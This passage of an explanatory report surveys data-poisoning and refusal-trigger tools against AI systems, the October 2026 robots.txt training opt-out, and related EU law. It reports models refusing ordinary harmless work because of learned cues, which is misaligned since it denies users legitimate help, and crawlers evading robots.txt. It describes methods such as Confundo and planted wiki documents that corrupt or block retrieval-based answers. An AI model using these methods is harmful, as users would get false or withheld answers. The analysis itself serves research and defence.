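This weakens one of the better arguments for Nightshade. Its developers pointed out that a company able to detect the altered pictures would probably leave them out of training, which is what many artists want anyway. But a company with a tool like LightShed could clean the pictures and use them. The argument still holds for companies that would rather discard a suspicious picture than clean it, and many might do so because billions of other pictures are available.

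### Text that is harder to memorise

*ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a text tool with a more modest aim than Nightshade. It is meant to stop a language model from memorising one person's text and repeating it word for word, without making the model worse at anything else.

The ExpShield paper argues that a model memorises a text mainly through its hard-to-predict tokens, which would likely include a surname or an unusual diagnosis. ExpShield uses a small open-weight model to find these tokens, then disrupts them with additions that visitors to the page can't see. The most effective version splits the words with invisible characters, so that a model trains on odd fragments instead of the original tokens.

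To measure the risk to a single text x, the researchers first define its exposure:

E(x) = −ln(share of comparison texts that the model finds at least as easy to predict as x)

They then subtract the exposure under a model that never trained on x. Suppose x is among the easiest 10% of texts for that model, and among the easiest 1% for the model that did train on it. Exposure rises from 2.3 to 4.6, so training added 2.3. In one test, the difference stayed below 0.5 for every protected text, which is smaller than a move from the easiest 10% to roughly the easiest 6%.

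The researchers also ran membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a text was in the training data. The table gives the chance that the best attack ranks a text from the training data above one that wasn't in it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect attack would score 1. "Moderate" allows changes equal to 40% of the text's length, and "heavy" allows changes equal to its full length.

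| Text and model | Unprotected | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health text, GPT-2 | 0.888 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Health text, GPT-2 primed to memorise | 0.953 | 0.587 | 0.550 |
| Health text, Llama 2 7B | 0.986 | 0.753 | 0.630 |
| News, OPT-125M primed to memorise | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.621 |
| Company emails, OPT-350M | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.684 |

The paper's main result is the fall from 0.95 to 0.55. The emails, which contain names and other personal information, had the weakest protection of the five. All these models are small by current standards.

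Liu and colleagues assume a trainer who ignores robots.txt but doesn't try to strip out the changes. They argue that stripping would mean checking hundreds of billions of tokens. This isn't very reassuring, because companies already process all their training text several times, and deleting a known list of invisible characters is among the easiest steps they could add. The researchers accept that stripping is possible, but they expect a trainer to find it simpler and legally safer to drop the marked text altogether, which the text's owner would like even better.

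Widespread use of ExpShield could also harm people who don't use it. When the researchers protected 80% of the texts, the unprotected ones were more exposed than if none had been protected, apparently because ordinary text had become the exception. When only 5% were protected, the rest were slightly less exposed. Actual use on the web is likely to be much closer to 5% than to 80%.

### Text that spoils answers

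Confundo acts when an AI system reads text to answer a question. Many AI products do this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software cuts documents into short pieces, finds the pieces most similar to the user's question and gives them to a model as the basis for its answer. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write short passages that spoil those answers. They mainly study this as an attack, but also propose it as a defence for web content, with a personal homepage as the example.

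The person planting the passage doesn't need access to the system. They choose a question they expect users to ask, and the trained model writes a passage to go in the page. During training, the model earns a reward for passages that

- are similar enough to the question for the software to retrieve them;
- make a substitute model give the intended kind of answer;
- still work when the user rephrases the question or the software cuts the passage in two;
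- read like normal text, so that filters don't notice them.

Meeting the third requirement is the main advance, because slight rephrasing could halve the effect of earlier methods. Under realistic conditions, Confundo was up to 1.68 times as effective as those methods at producing a chosen wrong answer, and up to 1.78 times as effective at making a system invent a wrong answer.

A homepage owner would still have to guess which questions matter. The true text also stays on the page, so a question the owner hadn't anticipated might retrieve the real address with nothing to contradict it.

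*How I Rickrolled an AI*, an unsigned account of a small experiment, suggests what users see when such planting works. The experimenter built a comedy page about George Washington and hid several paragraphs in it about an invented historian. A summarising website presented the historian's theory as real scholarship, and in one version all the study questions it generated were about that theory. ChatGPT repeatedly detected that something was wrong. The experimenter concedes that a student who did nothing worse than use a summarising tool could have believed the summary.

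### Decoy pages and decoy words

Another approach is to feed crawlers false content. *Poisoning Well*, an undated blog post, describes a site that publishes a nonsense copy of each article, with many of the words replaced at random. The link to each copy is marked with a request that search engines not follow it. The blogger assumes that Google will honor the request and AI crawlers won't. Programs such as Nepenthes and Iocaine instead trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Iocaine is jokingly described as the deadliest poison known to AI, a claim that Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* notes nobody can verify.

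Decoy pages like these protect personal data poorly, because any crawler can still access the real article. The blogger admits this, doubts that one person's decoys will achieve much, and hopes that many writers will join in.

ShieldFont, from the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the type foundry Playtype, puts the decoys in the article itself. It replaces about a quarter of the content words in a page's code with others that fit the grammar, and a special font displays the original words on the screen. In an example quoted in Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, readers see a sentence about a knight riding his horse into battle, but the code has "engine" in place of "horse".

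The font's makers told Creative Bloq that 55.8% of the passages they tested no longer made the same factual claim, which means about 44% still did (*Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*). The current version mainly targets common English nouns, so a surname, street name or phone number would probably pass through unchanged. That makes the font a bad fit for a contact page, though it may be reasonable protection for an essay.

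ShieldFont's makers acknowledge other limits. Anyone with the font file can reverse the substitutions, and the makers recovered every word pair from their own file. A program that reads text from a picture of the page also gets the real words. The makers don't claim that the altered text damages a model, but the October 2026 post *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE* (SugarRhi~, 2026) recommended ShieldFont and Nightshade as tools that both protect people's work and poison AI training. More than 130 people reshared the post.

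Sans AI, from RMIT University in Melbourne, withholds the text instead of falsifying it. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, found that its output for web pages replaces every letter with an arbitrary code that only the attached font can draw. The output also contains a hidden notice telling AI systems that the author hasn't consented, similar to those Zhong and colleagues tested on homepages. A separate option for social media reverses the order of the letters and swaps some for Cyrillic ones that look the same. MacWright expects this to confuse scrapers only mildly.

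### Blind readers and search engines

Screen readers, which read pages aloud or send them to a braille display, take their text from the page's code, as many scrapers do. A font that displays different text from what is in the code will therefore mislead or shut out blind visitors, unless the developer gives them another way to read the page.

A blind blogger tested a document in the Sans AI font for The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026). Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, reported that the document was empty in two programs and read nothing in a third. Apple's image recognition produced only a short summary, which changed with each attempt. Claude couldn't extract the text either, but it read all nine paragraphs from an image of the page. The test covered only one document and one AI system, but the screen reader's failure follows directly from how the font works. RMIT warns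 users about problems with copying, searching and translation, but doesn't mention screen readers.

According to ShieldFont's *Live demo*, the page hides the decoys from screen readers and has a button that reveals the real words. The browser must first solve a puzzle, which takes about 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer and up to 14 on a slow device. The delay makes mass scraping more expensive, but only people who need the button have to wait.

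The Inclusive Lens reports that VoiceOver read out meaningless words from the ShieldFont demo and that the button could not be found. The demo page does contain the button, so the screen reader may not have detected it, or the blogger may have opened a different example. ShieldFont's documentation advises against using the font where accessibility law applies.

Other readers also see the decoys. *ShieldFont* (Posch, 2026) drew a furious comment from someone with poor eyesight who makes the browser use a fixed, readable font. The decoys appear in that font, in a phone's simplified reading view and in a text-only browser. People who use special fonts for dyslexia would have the same problem, and might think the author writes strangely.

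Search engines also read the code, so ShieldFont could lower a page's ranking or make it appear for the wrong searches. Posch suggests using it on archived pages or pages that search engines have been told to skip. The blogger with the nonsense copies blocked Google from them and planned to watch the ranking of one popular article, but gives no result. It is reasonable to expect both methods to harm search ranking, but nobody has measured this.

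### Compared with refusal triggers

The table compares these tools with refusal triggers, assuming each works as intended. "User" means the person using the AI system. Some entries are judgements, because most of the tools' effects on other people are untested.

| Method | Acts during | Does the user notice? | Withheld or falsified | Who must take part | Who else it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
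| Refusal triggers | Live reading | Usually | Withheld | One person | Anyone with a harmless question about the material |
| Fawkes | Training use | Rarely | Falsified | One person, for most of their photographs | People the system mistakes for them |
| Glaze | Training use | Perhaps, from a poor imitation | Falsified | One artist | Few people |
| Nightshade | Training use | Perhaps, from odd pictures | Falsified | Enough people to supply many pictures of one subject | Everyone who asks the generator for that subject |
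| ExpShield | Training use | No | Partly withheld | One person | Unprotected people, if most others use it |
| Confundo | Live reading | Rarely | Falsified | One person | People who believe the answers |
| Decoy pages | Mostly training use | Rarely | False copy, with the original left readable | Many people | Users of the model, if it works |
| ShieldFont | Both | Sometimes | Partly falsified | One person per page, many to affect a model | Screen-reader users and people using search or translation |
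| Sans AI | Both | Usually | Withheld | One person | Screen-reader users |

### What an operator can detect

As with altered photographs and posts, the operator of an AI system needs to clean only the material that causes refusals. Suppose a company processes a million pages, a thousand of them protected. If the protection causes refusals, the company's software produces a list of about a thousand pages to clean or send to another model. If the protected pages instead contain falsehoods, the company has to check all million pages or accept the errors. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages would flag nearly 10,000 of them, so most of its warnings would be false.

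This is an advantage for poisoning only while the changes are hard to recognise. A ShieldFont page comes with a ShieldFont file, and invisible characters are easy to search for. LightShed's reported accuracy suggests that Nightshade pictures are recognisable too. Once an operator knows the signature, the protected material is almost as easy to pick out as material that causes a refusal.

The owner also learns much less from poisoning than from a refusal trigger. Aphyr could give Claude a link and see the chat stop. A photographer who uses Nightshade usually can't find out whether a company collected the pictures, filtered them out, cleaned them or trained on them, and a strange result from a generator years later could have many causes. A distinctive falsehood can prove that a system read the poisoned text, but only if it appears in an answer someone receives. The invented historian in *How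 I Rickrolled an AI* proved that the summarising website had read the hidden text, because the name appeared nowhere else.

### Whether a refusal is the more honest protest

One argument for refusal triggers is that they mislead users less than poisoning does. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can open the page, but a user who gets a false answer may act on it. This argument is strong for personal data, because a false statement about a real person can hurt that person as well as the user, and an invented home address may be where somebody lives.

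But a refusal can be misleading too. When alarming text or a test string stops a model, the user usually gets a safety notice and may conclude that the page is dangerous or that their question broke a rule. The operator of the Wikipedia agent removed a harmless goal for roughly this reason. Whether the explanation is wrong or missing, the user doesn't learn that the owner objects, which is the point of a protest.

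Some people who plant falsehoods are more open about it. The blogger behind *Poisoning Well* tells human visitors which link leads to nonsense. ShieldFont's makers have published how their font works, and told Creative Bloq that they reject "the idea that publishing is the same as consenting". This openness doesn't help someone who later reads the false text in a chatbot's answer, but planting falsehoods openly is at least as clear a protest against AI companies as copying a test string.

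A plain notice is the most honest option because it gives the real reason. The Sans AI notice also asks the model to pass the author's objection on to the user. However, models mostly ignored plain notices in the 2025 homepage tests. Sans AI also hides its notice from screen readers, so a blind visitor may get neither the text nor the explanation.

Honesty also matters less to someone who isn't protesting. A person hiding from a stalker owes the stalker no explanation, and may well be safer if an AI system gives a wrong location than if it refuses to answer, provided the wrong location doesn't lead the stalker to someone else.

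## The shared robots.txt opt-out of October 2026

A site owner who objects to AI training can also say so openly in robots.txt, the file that crawlers should check before fetching anything else from a site. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a shared opt-out entry in that file, based on a proposal by an engineer at Anthropic. The entry is only a signal, so it works only if the company running the crawler honours it. It covers training but not live reading by AI systems, the reverse of a refusal trigger.

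### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, a software developer, proposed robots.txt in February 1994, after robots had swamped web servers with rapid requests. According to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), the original text described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a formal version, RFC 9309, in 2022.

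A robots.txt file contains groups of rules, each of which names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if none does. When two rules conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies. A site owner can therefore block OpenAI's GPTBot from a whole site except one folder.

The robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. To block a crawler, the site owner has to make the server reject it, which works only if the server can recognise the crawler.

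The file must also be at the top level of a host, and each subdomain needs its own. An academic whose homepage is a folder on a university's server can't add one, because only the university controls the top level.

### The signal in the IETF draft

Before October, an owner had to name every company's crawler and keep adding new ones. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed a simpler method in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft he submitted to the IETF. The owner writes an ordinary group of rules, but names a use of the content instead of a crawler. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

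```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This opts everything except the press kit out of training. Older software should skip the group, as it would any group naming a crawler it doesn't know.

Under this draft, a group marked with an asterisk doesn't count as a training preference, even if it blocks every robot, as Kessler (2026) points out in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*. Existing rules for particular companies also don't apply to the others. Site owners who thought they had opted out years ago will need to add the new group.

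Kelley takes his definition of training from *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group is still debating. The definition covers "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model", where an asset is any digital file or stream. That should include training an image generator further on one artist's work. It excludes training models used only to classify, rank or score. This is a large gap for someone worried about their photographs, because a company could train a face recognition system on an opted-out site's photographs without going against the stated preference.

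OpenAI's commitment may be narrower. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to honour preferences about "foundational generative AI training", but doesn't explain whether "foundational" excludes later, smaller rounds of training. It plans to publish details when it implements the signal.

Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit one. The working group had already adopted a different draft, which attaches preferences to content through a Content-Usage rule in robots.txt or a similar header sent with the page. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called the companies' decision to back Kelley's version before any review "the antithesis" of the standards process. But Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that Kelley's draft could become the usual method because the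 companies behind it include the largest search and AI providers. She adds that many existing crawlers could read it sooner than the working group's version.

### When each company will start

None of the four had announced a working version by early November 2026.

| Company | Start date | Effect on pages used in live answers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | None, but owners can set a separate preference |
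| Google | Early 2027 | Also removes the site from some Gemini answers, unless the owner says otherwise |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | None announced |
| Anthropic | Work has started, no date given | None announced |

The last column concerns grounding, a form of live reading in which a company supplies a model with pages from a search index while it answers. Google's existing robots.txt name, Google-Extended, covers both training and grounding in its Gemini apps. If a site uses the shared signal and doesn't mention Google-Extended, Google will treat it as having refused both. Someone who wants AI systems to leave their homepage alone will probably welcome this, but a shop that wants Gemini to recommend it may not. The shop can add an explicit rule allowing Google-Extended, but that name also covers training. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson,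 2026) reports that Google's documentation describes no way to refuse training while keeping grounding. Kessler interprets Google's plans to mean that the explicit rule would restore grounding alone. Google will need to clarify what the rule does before site owners can rely on it.

Microsoft lets site owners refuse AI training, AI search grounding, or both, and still appear in Bing's ordinary results, according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026). Owners can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but refuse it in the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses.

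On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating its older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as limits on AI use. (*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives 1 February, but that is when the new controls start.) Once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags on every page of that site. An owner who relies on the old tags and updates only a few pages could therefore expose the rest.

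### What the signal doesn't cover

The signal doesn't keep crawlers away, and a company that honours it may still fetch and store the page for another purpose. A week before the announcements, Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* that Google had described robots.txt as a standard for crawling, not for how companies use content. Kelley's signal uses the same file to express a preference about use but doesn't change the crawling rules. A site owner who wants to keep crawlers out still needs a separate rule or a block on the server.

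The opt-out also can't remove anything a model has already learned. Fox (2026) explains in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that an opt-out affects only future training. A person who moved in 2024 and adds the signal in 2027 may protect the new address, but several models could already have learned the old one.

Meta has not committed to the signal. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called it "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This is a serious weakness, since a copy of a page in someone else's archive may not include the preference. Bannister still thought the signal worth having as one more control among many.

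Springer also objected that training remains permitted unless an owner opts out. This is probably true in practice, because a company that wants the text has a reason to treat a missing signal as permission. Formally, a file without the signal expresses no preference, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do in that case.

### One person's blog, post and email

Suppose Ana, who lives in Lisbon, mentions her new street on her own blog, in a public Facebook post, and in an email to a friend. The friend pastes the email into an AI assistant to get help with a reply.

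| | Blog | Public Facebook post | Pasted email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site or account? | Ana | Meta, with some settings for Ana | The friend |
| Training use | The shared signal, plus rules for companies outside it | An objection to Meta, or a private account | The friend's training setting |
| Live reading | Server blocks, and robots.txt for fetchers that obey it | A private account | Nothing Ana can set |
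| Copies already collected | No control on the site | No account setting | The friend can delete the chat |

Ana has the most control over the blog. She can add the shared signal and keep her existing rules for individual crawlers, which OpenAI says it will keep respecting. If she wants to keep assistants out as well, Fox recommends having the server refuse requests from the robots that fetch pages for users. She would have to check her hosting company's settings. On Cloudflare, a large network provider, the option to "block" AI training also shuts out Google's, Apple's and Bing's crawlers, while the option to "disallow" it keeps the site in search.

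She can't edit Facebook's robots.txt. According to *Can you stop AI companies from training on what you write?* (Folgner, 2026), Meta trains on adults' public posts, and users in the United States can only submit a form, which Meta reviews case by case. Europeans have an enforceable right to object. Making the account private protects later posts, though a friend who can see them could still copy one.

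Her options would differ on other services. LinkedIn turns training on by default, so US users must find the setting and turn it off themselves. The setting doesn't cover past posts. Substack passes a writer's opt-out request on to AI companies that choose to respect it. Reddit licenses its users' comments to AI companies and offers no individual opt-out setting.

None of these controls covers the email, because Ana's friend supplied it. Keller and Thomson's draft has a category for giving material to a generative model, but it excludes material that the user provides directly, so a future signal for live reading based on that definition wouldn't cover the email either. The working group hasn't decided whether pasting a link counts as providing the material, so the exclusion might not apply if the friend had given the assistant the address of Ana's blog.

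A refusal trigger has one advantage here because it travels with the text. If Ana had put a working trigger in the email, the assistant might have refused to read it. But her friend would have got a confusing safety notice, and could have deleted the trigger and tried again.

### Whether crawlers obey

Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties tracked by the analytics company ScalePost. Only 0.15% were for robots.txt, according to Abu-Fadel. This sounds like evidence that the companies rarely check the file, but a crawler needs to read it only once in a while before fetching thousands of pages. RFC 9309 lets crawlers reuse a copy for up to 24 hours. The 0.15% comes to 1.5 million requests, or at most

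1,500,000 ÷ (30 days × 50 properties × 4 companies) = 250

per company, per property, per day on average. That is far more than one a day, although large publishers have many subdomains and each company runs several crawlers. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers then obeyed the rules, and an average could hide a crawler that never looked.

Controlled tests are more informative. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the rules on their university's websites and watched how 130 self-identified robots responded over 40 days. Robots were less likely to follow stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. One institution's logs can't represent the whole web, but the result is worrying for anyone relying on a complete ban.

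The best-known accusation is against Perplexity, an AI search company. In August 2025, Cloudflare published evidence that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had barred it, including new test sites. Its crawler reportedly posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and changed network addresses to avoid blocks. Perplexity denied this and called the report a sales pitch. Cloudflare does have an interest, since it sells protection against crawlers, but the new test sites make its evidence harder to dismiss.

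Fox claims that most fetchers acting for a user ignore robots.txt, and the companies' documentation largely supports this. Besides OpenAI's warning about ChatGPT-User, Google and Perplexity have said that their user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, and Meta has said that its fetcher may bypass it. Anthropic, however, tells site owners that they can use robots.txt to block Claude-User. "Most" therefore fairly describes what large companies say they do, but it doesn't measure how often their fetchers ignore a rule. The homepage tests by Zhong and colleagues, in which the effect of robots.txt ranged from none to moderate, don't settle this either.

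The companies argue that asking an assistant to open a page is much the same as opening it in a browser. This is reasonable when the user wants a single recipe, but less persuasive when the user asks an agent to read everything a private person has ever posted.

### Who can use the controls

A crawler that obeys robots.txt can follow only the preferences a site has stated. Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* (2026) found that three in four of the world's top sites publish the file, but that few name individual crawlers. Zyte sells scraping services, but its finding is consistent with how hard it is to keep a long list of crawlers up to date. The largest sites make more effort. By August 2024, 35.7% of the top 1,000 blocked GPTBot, up from 5% when OpenAI introduced it a year earlier.

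Individuals find this much harder. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and examined how artists' websites were set up. Nearly all the artists surveyed wanted a way to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60% weren't familiar with robots.txt. Over three quarters of the artists' sites were on hosting platforms, most of which didn't let customers edit the file. Squarespace offered a simple switch to block AI crawlers, but only about 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on.

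The shared signal removes one of these obstacles, the need to know every crawler's name. It could help a lot if hosting platforms add it as a clearly labelled switch, but it doesn't help people who have never heard of the file and whose platform doesn't mention it. These were also professionals with portfolios to protect. Someone whose only personal web page is an employer-written profile is probably even less likely to know about the control, and couldn't use it anyway.

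Keller and Thomson also acknowledge that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from a particular server, not from any particular person. If a local newspaper allows training, its file does not show what the people named in its articles want.

By June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had imposed a binding requirement on Google, PPC Land reports, and this led Google to begin testing a switch that removes a site from AI answers in its search engine. The switch is again for site owners, and it doesn't affect training, so an owner who wants to refuse both uses has to set two controls.

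### Reserving rights under EU copyright law

European law gives some opt-outs legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The permission doesn't apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online material could be by "machine-readable means". Article 3 gives research organisations a separate permission that rightholders can't opt out of.

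The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and following these reservations. Cooper notes that companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice commit to following machine-readable preferences. All four companies behind the shared signal have signed, but Meta declined in 2025. So although OpenAI calls its support voluntary, ignoring the signal in Europe could be risky once it is widely used.

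In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that a Dutch publisher hadn't validly reserved its rights against a news-monitoring company, because the publisher's robots.txt named only certain AI robots. A signal that names a use rather than particular robots would avoid that problem, at least for the uses it covers.

German courts considered whether an ordinary sentence is machine-readable when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which compiles image collections for AI training. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that it might be, because AI can now understand plain language. In December 2025 the appeal court ruled against Kneschke, finding that the written ban in the website's terms hadn't been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. It is still possible to argue that the same sentence would count today.

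Only copyright owners can reserve a work, whatever wording they use. Ana can reserve the text of her blog because she owns it, but not a newspaper article about her, which she doesn't own, or her street name, which copyright doesn't protect.

### Objecting under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to what Ana needs because it gives rights to the person the data is about. Article 21 lets people object, on grounds relating to their own situation, when an organisation uses their data on the legal basis of "legitimate interests", as AI companies commonly do for training. The company must then stop using the data unless it can show "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

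The right applies wherever the data appears, so Ana could object to a company's use of a newspaper article that names her. But she has to know which company has the article, explain her situation, and give enough detail for the company to find the data. Even then, removing the data from a trained model may be technically difficult.

The email that Ana's friend pasted is harder still. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which would normally include the friend's use of the assistant. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant, so Ana could object to its training on the email, but she probably doesn't know that the company has a copy.

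Courts have not treated AI training on public posts as generally unlawful. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, and gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. The objection form is therefore an important part of the legal case for training, which is one reason it matters that users must go through several menus to reach it.

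In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board also listed measures that could help to justify collecting personal data from the web for AI, such as leaving out sites whose owners object through robots.txt and keeping a list on which people can object in advance. The list could help people who don't control a site. The Board presented both measures as examples, not as requirements in every case.

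### Whether a refusal trigger has legal effect

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a refusal trigger can reserve copyright or count as a GDPR objection. Some triggers look much weaker than others under the wording of the law.

A reservation has to be express, and Anthropic's test string, though machine-readable, contained no statement about copying or data mining. A passage about biological weapons doesn't either, and an altered photograph contains no statement at all. A written notice on a homepage has a better chance of qualifying if it plainly reserves the right to mine the text. It would still raise the question the Hamburg courts considered, and a company could reasonably ask why the owner hid it from human readers or didn't use robots.txt.

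Article 21(5) of the GDPR allows people to object "by automated means using technical specifications", but a refusal trigger isn't an agreed specification for objecting, and it doesn't identify the person objecting or the data they mean. A notice with the person's name and a clear objection would be stronger, though if a crawler copies the page and nobody reads it, the company may not have received the objection in any useful sense. Anyone who wants a legal effect would do better to send the company an ordinary objection and, if they own a site, add the shared signal.

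Planting a trigger could carry some legal risk. EU countries must make it a crime to seriously hinder a computer system by intentionally inputting data without the right to do so, at least when the case isn't minor. The UK's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer's operation, and US law covers intentionally causing damage by transmitting code or information without authorisation. Legislators wrote these rules with more obvious attacks in mind, and there seem to be no reported cases about refusal triggers.

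The risk for someone like Aphyr looks low, since the AI system fetched the text itself and the result was usually one paused chat. The Wikipedia editors would have a somewhat harder case to make because they meant to stop a particular agent, though they could answer that nobody had to let it read the page. Someone who sent the same text to a hospital or a bank to stop its AI system from working would be in a much worse position.

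## Why some triggers work and how long they last

A refusal trigger works only while a model or a safety classifier happens to react to it, and the person who planted it usually can't control that. No company has promised to honour refusal triggers, though Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to honour the shared training opt-out.

| Planted content | Systems tested | Best measured effect | Easiest known way round it | Latest known status |
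|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test string | Claude models | Stopped replies reliably when formatted as code | Delete the string before Claude reads it | Disabled by May 2026, according to Frichette |
| Homepage notice with a scripted reply (Zhong and colleagues) | Models from OpenAI, Google and Baidu | 97% to 100% refusals from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Paste in the page's text without the notice | No known repeat on current assistants |
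| Notice citing computer-misuse law (Lee and colleagues) | Web agents, including GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 | Stopped GPT-5.2 in about 73% of runs | Switch to Gemma 4, which stopped in about 3% | Worked on GPT-5.2, barely on Gemma 4 |
| Altered photographs (Shao and colleagues) | Six small open-weight models | 95% refusals if the owner knew the question, 86% if not | Use a model the owner didn't prepare for, or add noise | Published in April 2026, untested on closed models |
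| Line of text added to posts (Yan and colleagues) | Small open-weight models | Llama 3.1 8B guessed no traits correctly | Have another model clean the post first | Published in February 2026, untested on GPT and Gemini |
| Alarming text in a tracking script (veritas) | Two settings of OpenAI's Astra, and GLM-5.3 | Refusals in both OpenAI settings, one reported result each | Use GLM-5.3, which complied | Worked on Astra in late October 2026 |

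Ranking the methods by these figures would be a mistake. Zhong and colleagues counted refusals to questions about mostly invented websites, whereas Yan and colleagues counted correct guesses, so a wrong guess improved their result as much as a refusal did. The photographs and posts also had an advantage over the homepages, because the researchers could tune them using the target model's parameters.

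### Why models refuse harmless tasks

Models often react to a passage about poison in a script that identifies browsers, even though the passage poses no real danger. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. During safety training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, but much of the wording in those requests is harmless. In the paper's example, someone wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the model may also learn to associate refusing with making a video and with asking for help. The researchers call this harmless wording a refusal trigger, but "cue" is a less confusing name because nobody planted it.

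Safety training usually mixes harmful and harmless examples. In simplified form, it minimises

L = α · L_refuse + (1 − α) · L_answer

L_refuse measures how badly the model does at refusing harmful requests, and L_answer measures how badly it does at answering harmless ones. The developer chooses α between 0 and 1, and at α = 1 the model trains only on refusals.

To isolate the cues, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless requests at three levels, each further from the original.

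The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 previously altered not to refuse. With α at 0.2, its refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 3.63% to 71.37%. On the most heavily reworded requests, it rose less, from 2.01% to 45.38%. Llama 2, trained with a related method, showed the same pattern. This is fairly good evidence for the hypothesis, because the requests were all harmless and differed mainly in how closely they resembled the training data.

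The evidence from inside the model is weaker because it is only a correlation. A language model turns its input into lists of numbers at each layer. Xue and colleagues compared these numbers for everyday requests and for the cues, and found that the requests Llama 2 refused were closer to the cues than those it answered. They didn't alter the numbers to see whether the refusals would stop.

As a remedy, they also tested using the cues themselves as the harmless examples in training. With 248 of these, the results were much better than with about 22,000 general-purpose examples. The altered Llama 3 refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems when trained with the general examples, but only 0.99% when trained with the cues. Its refusals of everyday requests fell from 57.22% to 21.11%.

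The paper says this brings refusals below their level before safety training, but most of its figures don't support that. The model still refused 59.21% of a set of harmless requests chosen to be difficult, compared with 16.83% before safety training. The remedy also made the model a little less safe, raising its compliance with one set of harmful requests to 7.95%, from 1.36% with the general examples.

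All of these tests used small models and requests typed by a user, and a program identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. It is reasonable to infer that planted text works the same way, but these tests didn't check that. If a request to make a video can be refused because of its association with fraud, text that names a poison should be much more likely to cause a refusal. This explanation doesn't cover everything in the table. The scripted homepage notice probably worked because models followed its instructions, and the altered photographs didn't need safety training to work.

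### One document against several models

If developers train their models to refuse similar things, text that blocks one model might block others. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on retrieval-augmented generation systems, the kind that Confundo targets. The paper studied it as an attack, in which someone adds one document to a shared collection, such as a wiki, to stop a system from answering a harmless question.

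For each question, GPT-5.2 wrote a document that made answering look dangerous, offensive or unlawful, but contained no instruction to refuse. A practice system then checked whether the document would rank among the top three search results and whether a stand-in model would refuse after reading it. If either check failed, GPT-5.2 tried again with a record of what had gone wrong. The researchers then put the finished document into a system they hadn't used for practice.

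The researchers used 200 questions from each of three public collections, leaving out any that a model couldn't answer without the planted document. The table shows some of the results for one collection. Each row names a stand-in model, and the other columns show the share of questions each model refused when the document was planted.

| Stand-in model | Itself | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
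|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.0% | 59.2% | 42.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.3% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 61.6% | 64.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 53.7% | 61.8% | 90.7% |

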